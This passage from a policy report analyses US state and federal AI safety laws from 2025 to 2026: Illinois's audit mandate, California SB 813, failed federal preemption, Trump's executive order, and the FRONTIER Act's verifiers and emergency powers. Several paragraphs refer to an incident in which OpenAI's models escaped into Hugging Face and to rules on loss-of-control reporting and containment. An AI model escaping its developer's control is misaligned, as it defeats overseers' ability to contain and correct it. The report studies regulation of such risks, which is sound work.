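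The companies' support probably helped the audit requirement survive in Illinois more than the text borrowed from California did. New York had adopted the same text two months earlier without an audit requirement, so the text alone cannot explain the outcome in Illinois. Pritzker then signed the bill even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

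### Auditors that nobody has to hire

Other states took up outside checks but did not require any developer to undergo them. Much of the push came from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs) and sponsored California's SB 813.

Under Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of that bill, from March 2025, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given an AI product's developer a defence against any lawsuit over injury or property damage, except one alleging intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this civil immunity and warned that it gives people less reason to be careful. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both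 opposed the bill.

By May 2025 McNerney had reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could have produced evidence that it had not. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the presumption as well. It makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer that passes an audit can show the result to a court, which decides how much weight to give it.

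McNerney also removed a proposed state commission that would have written safety standards. The bill's remaining requirement is that California's Government Operations Agency publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. The law states that no company has to hire one. The Senate approved this version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

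The Business Software Alliance (2026) still opposed SB 813 after those concessions. It feared that once courts could consider voluntary audits, companies would feel obliged to buy them. Such pressure is plausible and would give the law more effect than its wording suggests. One of the alliance's members, OpenAI, had endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois three months earlier, though an association's position need not match every member's.

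*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes three more state measures, in Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio. All six compare as follows.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Must a developer undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires a yearly compliance audit | Yes, from 2028 |
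| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Has the state designate qualified IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Has AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Has a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025, still pending | Would let the attorney general license IVOs that apply | No |

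Connecticut's pilot is the closest to SB 813's original bargain, because a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Under Ohio's bill, an independent verification organization (IVO) could lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry or its methods became obsolete. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by licensing IVOs and requiring the largest developers to use them.

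### Who is qualified, and who pays

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". According to Latham & Watkins, candidates are scarce because financial auditors may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no formal audit experience or be too close to the developers.

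Kalkar and colleagues add that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. People who have the same friends and agree on which risks matter may miss the same things. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators or accredits other organizations to certify them.

The testing methods are also immature. An evaluator can apply a test correctly even though nobody has shown that it measures what it is supposed to. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how good they are, so this is a smaller problem for Illinois than for a law that asked auditors to judge safety. But for the same reason, a favourable report is weak evidence that a model is safe.

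Developers in Illinois pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if one refused a top rating. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but auditors know that a developer can still replace them the following year for being strict. Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as a 2002 federal law restricts financial auditors. Illinois has no explicit rule against this.

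The paper's main remedy is to have developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund and have an independent administrator assign each of them a qualified evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick the replacement. American drug makers already pay fees that support the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

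To improve evaluators' competence, Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying them professionally and hiding proficiency tests among their routine cases. An oversight body would recheck a sample of finished evaluations. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

A common fund would remove much of auditors' incentive to be lenient, but most of the bodies it needs do not exist. Illinois would also have to amend its law, which requires the developer to hire the auditor. The proposal comes from people who work in AI evaluation and could benefit from a well-funded market for it. But Anthropic, which would be one of the companies paying, also suggested pooled funding in its June 2026 policy framework.

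The Business Software Alliance argues that legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before they designate anyone to do it, and that they should rely on international standards. NYU Stern expects the Illinois deadline to push firms to develop the missing skills and methods. California's criteria for a competent independent verification organization are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first auditors may have to start work without them.

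Nobody can tell who is right until the first audits are done. The Illinois law sets a deadline for publishing an audit report but none for finishing the audit, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or later. The first reports will show how strictly auditors interpret "substantially complied" and how much of them developers redact. A second year of audits will show whether a developer drops an auditor that criticised it. Favourable reports will be hard to interpret at first, because they could result from a careful company, a vague framework or a lenient auditor.

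## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws can fight them in up to fifty legislatures, or they can ask Congress to override them all at once. Attempts at federal preemption failed in Congress in the summer of 2025 and again that winter. President Trump then signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws without action by Congress.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

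In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws, existing or new, for ten years. The clause contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws. Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

The clause was in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates the committee's text to 5 June. That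 text linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which helps states extend internet access.

This made the ban much weaker, and the states most likely to regulate frontier models would have been the least affected. According to Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a state risked its broadband funding under the final drafts only if it accepted a share of the new money. Split evenly among 56 states and territories, the new $500 million comes to about $9 million each, which California could easily have refused. Bullock quotes two commentators who argued at the time that small conservative states needed the broadband money, while California and New York could "afford to take a pass".

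### The coalition against it

The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. They had different reasons:

- Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their power to protect their own residents.
- Child-safety groups feared that states would lose the means to act against products that harm children.
- Some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, as Axios (2025) reported.
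- Republican dissenters also warned of deepfakes (realistic fake videos), lost jobs and an attack on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025).

These objections had little to do with catastrophic risk. People who mainly wanted to save laws on deepfakes and child safety also kept federal law from blocking SB 53.

Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, were on the other side, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

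Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. In late June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected companies to use that phrase against the exempt laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. She then sponsored an amendment to remove the ban with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

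The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the ban, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

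The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was in the Senate. A day earlier, Blackburn was willing to accept a five-year version, and once that deal collapsed, supporters of preemption had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. A much narrower vote would also have removed it, since the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed only four Republicans to join them, and several Republicans had already objected to the ban.

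The ban was especially hard to defend without a federal replacement, because opponents could cite every useful state law against it. Blackburn told a hearing in September that states had stepped in "because Congress has proven incapable of passing legislation" to protect creative work. At the same hearing Cruz revived the idea of preemption but did not explain what a federal standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. Adding federal duties has not won agreement either. A House draft of June 2026 paired them with a three-year bar on state laws about model development, and leading members of both parties criticised it harshly.

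### The defence bill

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, with Trump's public support. Congress passes this bill almost every year, and few members want to vote against the military over a clause on AI. But unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from the Democratic side. The attempt failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). The leaders left preemption out of the final text, so there was no floor vote to show how much support it had.

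### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, a few days after the final text of the defence bill came out. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), criticises "50 discordant" state standards and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national one.

An executive order can direct federal officials, but it cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can override one. The order directs officials to pressure the states, and Bullock, who works at the legal think tank LawAI, stresses that it isn't written to preempt any state law. He sees legal problems with most of the methods of pressure.

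| Method | What the order tells officials to do | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | States may usually regulate if they don't favour local firms |
| Broadband money | Withhold some BEAD funds from states whose laws the Commerce Department lists as "onerous" | Congress set the formula for the funds and did not mention AI laws |
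| Other grants | Look for grants that agencies can deny to such states | Each grant has its own statute, and few give an agency that much freedom |
| Disclosure standard | Have the Federal Communications Commission consider a standard that overrides state ones | The commission regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one |
| Deception rules | Have the Federal Trade Commission explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | A policy statement generally cannot override state law |

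The order suggests the task force argue that state laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, as Andreessen Horowitz had said of SB 1047. Bullock thinks this would probably fail. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws generally stand unless they deliberately discriminate against businesses from other states. Under an older test, from a 1970 case about packing Arizona cantaloupes, courts strike down a law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the court in that case distinguished the packing rule from safety laws, which it said states had long been entitled to pass. California could also point out that many of the companies SB 53 burdens are Californian.

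The funding threat was more serious. The order put at risk more than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion BEAD programme, the portion for purposes other than building networks. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled that the administration could not make transport grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, which suggests that states could win a similar case over AI. However, the BEAD statute makes funding decisions unusually hard to challenge. Bullock adds that even a state that expected to win might drop a bill to avoid waiting years for its money.

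The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The bill had to leave in place state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on the state's own use of AI. These exemptions did not apply to the lawsuits or the funding threats.

A leaked draft of the order had attacked SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The final version named only a Colorado law against unlawful bias in decisions made with AI. Bullock still thought SB 53 would probably become a target.

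### What the administration did in 2026

The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block (2026) wrote in its May newsletter that the department had still not published it. The delay weakened the rest of the order, because the broadband penalty depends on the list and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline runs from its publication.

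The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, recommends to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would rule out most of what California, New York and Illinois require. It would also stop states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States could still enforce general laws, including those against fraud. California might therefore still have been able to sue OpenAI for public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack, but not for breaching SB 53.

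The document offers very little to replace the state safety laws. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It does not propose that developers test their models or publish anything about catastrophic risk, and it opposes any new federal body to write AI rules. Like the 2025 ban, it therefore leaves a gap on frontier safety. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that the document also has no legal force.

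The task force targeted Colorado's discrimination law in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal in July still singled out the law, although Colorado had already repealed it.

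The equal protection argument would be of little use against the frontier laws, which don't regulate discrimination. As of early December 2026, no federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois law had become public. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in June 2026, found no sign that the administration had withheld money from a state over AI.

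### Do the three frontier laws conflict?

The administration's main argument for preemption is that complying with differing state laws is expensive, especially for start-ups. Kratsios told the Senate hearing in September 2025 that these differences give "more power" to large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Supporters of preemption add that differing laws slow the United States in its race with China.

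The frontier laws are a poor example of this problem. New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds and most of its definitions. Where the three laws differ, a large developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | One framework that covers every required subject |
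| Report most serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Report to all three states within 72 hours |
| File an ownership statement | No | Every two years | Every year | File in both states on their own schedules |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | One yearly audit |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for concerns | Yes | No | Yes | One channel that meets both states' rules |

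These duties do not conflict with one another. The burden comes from extra filings, fees and the risk that three attorneys general will interpret similar words differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard" but warns that developers must still plan for each state's requirements. The burden on start-ups is smaller because most of the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

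The patchwork argument is stronger for state AI laws in general than for the frontier laws. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to MultiState figures cited by S&P Global. They cover subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and a small company selling software nationwide may have to check many of them. The frontier laws could also diverge, since New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and California is considering compulsory audits. A federal standard could prevent that, but the present laws don't conflict enough to justify removing them without a replacement. Even AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point".

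### Whether the threat changed what states did

The order did not stop legislation in the states that mattered most for frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following spring. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois sponsor, told the Associated Press that her state is "pretty independent." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in the same story that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

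The threat may have worked better in other states. All three frontier laws come from states with Democratic governors, and Bullock had predicted that Republican politicians would be more inclined to avoid a fight with the administration. The outcome fits that prediction, but when nobody introduces a bill, there is little evidence of why. Colorado is not a clear case of deterrence either. Its governor, Jared Polis, had long disliked the discrimination law and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

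Little evidence suggests that the federal threat hastened the state laws. Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days after the Senate vote, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) connects the new text to Newsom's expert report. The vote probably helped the bill by removing the risk that Congress would make it pointless. In New York, Governor Hochul had to act on the RAISE Act by the end of the year anyway.

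The evidence that the threat of federal preemption made the state laws more alike is stronger, but still circumstantial. By copying California, legislators in New York and Illinois could preempt complaints that their own bills would add to a patchwork of state laws. But AI companies also wanted matching laws, and their lobbying alone could explain much of the similarity. All three states also let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard if one is adopted, which suggests that their legislators took the prospect of federal law seriously.

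State officials have not opposed federal regulation as such. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and public findings on incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also insisted that states keep their power to oversee the industry.

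## Federal bills to test and audit frontier models

Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 for federal oversight of safety testing. Several proposals already existed, and they differ mainly in who examines a model and what happens if the findings are bad. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model parameters and details of the training. A developer that released a model without taking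 part would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set a maximum fine.

The Energy Department is a reasonable choice to run the programme because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, and their staff may lawfully handle the secrets that a test of weapons knowledge requires. A private auditor would struggle to check whether a model's advice on a warhead was correct. But the programme would also study risks far from the department's expertise, including damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market.

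A developer must take part in the programme before it releases a model, but the bill sets no pass mark, and a bad result would not in itself stop the release. The department would give the developer a report and, within 360 days of enactment, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Like SB 53, the bill would largely gather evidence for later rules, but the government would produce much of that evidence itself.

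Hawley and Blumenthal pushed for a vote in September 2026, a year after they introduced the bill, without getting it enacted.

### Voluntary reviews and a 269-page draft

The Trump administration preferred to ask for cooperation. A few days before 4 June 2026, the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. Voluntary reviews can start without legislation and may give the government useful experience, but a company that expects a bad result can decline.

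On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier rules resembled those in Illinois. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum quality standards and given CAISI $100 million a year. The rest of its 269 pages covered subjects as far from frontier rules as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

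In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On 16 June more than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the block. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

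The draft also had trouble on the other side, because it added duties for developers as well as removing powers from states. The White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking the draft. On 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party, they introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending, and gives the larger ones all the duties of the smaller ones.

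| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and report regularly on risks from internal use |
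| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) assess its safety continuously |

The middle tier covers companies that are exempt from the main duties in California, New York and Illinois, such as a laboratory that spends heavily on research and earns $20 million a year. It would not cover a laboratory that had raised billions and earned nothing, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests.

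A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This limit is strange because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the thresholds, since they let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

Much of the framework section resembles SB 53. The biggest change is that the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer set the standard entirely by themselves. A vague promise might comply with SB 53 but fall short of the federal minimum, though how often would depend on the Under Secretary's rules.

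The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report more incidents. California requires them to report a loss of control or the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury, and the bill drops that condition. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had occurred. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the escape of its models into Hugging Face, which California said fell below its threshold.

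Breaches of these duties carry fines of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A developer that published no framework for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the incident reports could also sue, but their cases would have to wait if the federal government brought its own.

### Auditors for compliance, verifiers for adequacy

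The yearly audit would check whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The wording is nearly the same as in the Illinois law, but the federal auditor would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. That makes it easier to argue for access to the models themselves.

IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, covering models used inside the company as well as those on sale. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its tests and methods. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this arrangement because it keeps technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be obsolete.

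The IVO must report at least every six months, and the government and the developer receive each report at the same moment. The steps after that run on short deadlines:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

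If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must say so within seven days rather than wait for the next report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident. These provisions are useful because an assessment of this technology can be out of date within months.

The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections. A developer can be fined for withholding information or failing to respond, but one that responds on time and does too little has not clearly broken this part of the law. The Under Secretary's rules might add that requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

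The developer also chooses its IVO, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this: an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its business but little else, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". That protection may be needed to persuade anyone to enter the market, since no small firm could pay for a catastrophe, but it also means that victims of a merely careless IVO would recover nothing from it.

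### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American frontier law grants such an emergency power. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without advance notice if there was no time for it. The developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

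The bill does not make clear how urgent the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk is "present" as soon as the model creates it, even if the harm is years away. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model could rely on that wording, but a company would respond that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and the courts would have to decide.

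The bill also limits the government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company worried about arbitrary intervention might prefer a procedure with hearings and deadlines to the uncertain powers a president could otherwise claim. But if the Secretary were unwilling to act, other officials could not use their own powers to restrict a model on that ground.

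### How much risk is acceptable?

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

An invented example shows how sensitive that calculation is. Suppose that without the model there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a novice starts an engineered pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $10 trillion. Suppose also that the model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and multiplies the chance of a pandemic by *r*. Then:

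added expected loss = (*r* − 1) × 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = (*r* − 1) × $10 billion

The model passes if *r* is below 2.

| Estimate of *r* | Added expected loss per year | Result with $10 billion in benefits | Result with $20 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $2 billion | Pass | Pass |
| 2.0 | $10 billion | Fail, since benefits only equal the risk | Pass |
| 2.62 | $16.2 billion | Fail | Pass |

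The highest estimate in the table comes from the trial with 153 novices, which found that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Succeeding at laboratory tasks falls far short of starting a pandemic, but with evidence this uncertain, two honest verifiers could disagree about whether the model should pass. Since each IVO proposes its own methods and developers choose among IVOs, a developer would have a strong incentive to find out in advance which methods favour it.

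In the last column, doubling the benefits makes the same danger acceptable. Drug regulators make similar trade-offs, but patients who accept side effects usually hope to benefit from the drug themselves, whereas a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model. The bill doesn't say whose benefits count, or whether a developer may claim benefits that existing models already provide. If $9 billion of the $10 billion would come from older models anyway, the new model adds only $1 billion and fails once *r* reaches 1.1.

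The test could also excuse carelessness. A model with *r* at 1.5, and so an expected loss of $5 billion, would pass if its benefits were $10 billion. It would pass even if a $50 million safeguard that the developer left out would have cut *r* to 1.1 and the expected loss to $1 billion. A court applying reasonable care, the standard in SB 1047, would probably ask why the developer had not spent the $50 million. The FRONTIER Act's definition compares only total benefits with total risk, so the missing safeguard would not make the model fail. Adding a duty to take every safeguard worth its cost would fix this and keep the comparison.

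Some weighing of benefits is hard to avoid, because a rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk would probably prohibit every frontier model. The objection to this version of the test is that it produces a definite-looking answer from numbers nobody has. Under the emergency power, the Secretary could stop a model without first showing that the danger exceeded the benefits.

### State laws go first, federal rules follow

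The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements that AI developers make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Its override is much narrower than the June draft's block on laws about AI development, but it has no end date. According to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace.

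ARI points out that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, state rules would lapse at once, and Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin. Federal frameworks and compliance audits would be due by July 2028. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed, so if that licence came in July 2028, the first assessment might not arrive until January 2030. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect, which would require nothing of developers that they aren't already preparing for.

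The clause may also allow more state laws than the sponsors intended, because none of the three areas clearly includes a ban on releasing a dangerous model. A state might therefore lose its mild disclosure law but remain free to pass the release ban from SB 1047, unless a court found that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme. ARI worries instead that courts will interpret the clause too broadly and apply it to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

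The June draft included a set of protections for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July bill has none, although it lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. California's protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. An engineer in a state without such a law could report a danger but would have little defence against being fired for it.

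Even so, Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. In another release on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the revised bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but still wanted changes. The sponsor chose to publish these statements, but the reservations in them match those of the critics.

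### Trahan's November revisions

The disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July gave the bill's supporters a reason to hurry. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted a committee markup in September and new language on keeping models contained. The July text would have required a report of the escape but had no specific rule on preventing one. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

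On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes press releases. The revisions address three of the main criticisms. Federal law would set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. Evaluators would be assigned to developers, so developers could not pick a lenient one. The government could also issue corrective orders, a step between an IVO's advice, which a developer might ignore, and an emergency suspension.

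These changes would make the bill much stronger, but they remove what many companies wanted from it. Developers would answer to an additional regulator, since they would have to meet a federal minimum as well as any stricter state rules. The release presents the update as Trahan's own, and it is unclear whether Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors will accept it.

### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, began a separate negotiation. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is the majority leader and largely decides which bills reach the floor. Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, chairs the committee that would handle this bill.

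The proposals under discussion included a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block releases. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Government testers can use classified information and don't depend on a developer's fees, but a public body can have too few staff for its work, as the EU's small evaluation unit shows. Private testers can grow faster and pay their staff more, but they face the conflicts of interest that assigned evaluators are meant to reduce.

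The senators were close to proposing a bill in July when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026). Anthropic had called in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, so it probably objected to the bill's terms rather than to federal safety rules in general. The delay also suggests that the negotiators gave a lot of weight to one company's consent.

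Talks picked up again in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that, according to people familiar with the matter, this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the bill was largely a response to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of catastrophe. If the July report is right, the resignation can only have revived a negotiation that was already well advanced. The talks had reportedly stalled again by 29 September, and the senators had announced no agreement by early December.

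### What still divides the negotiators

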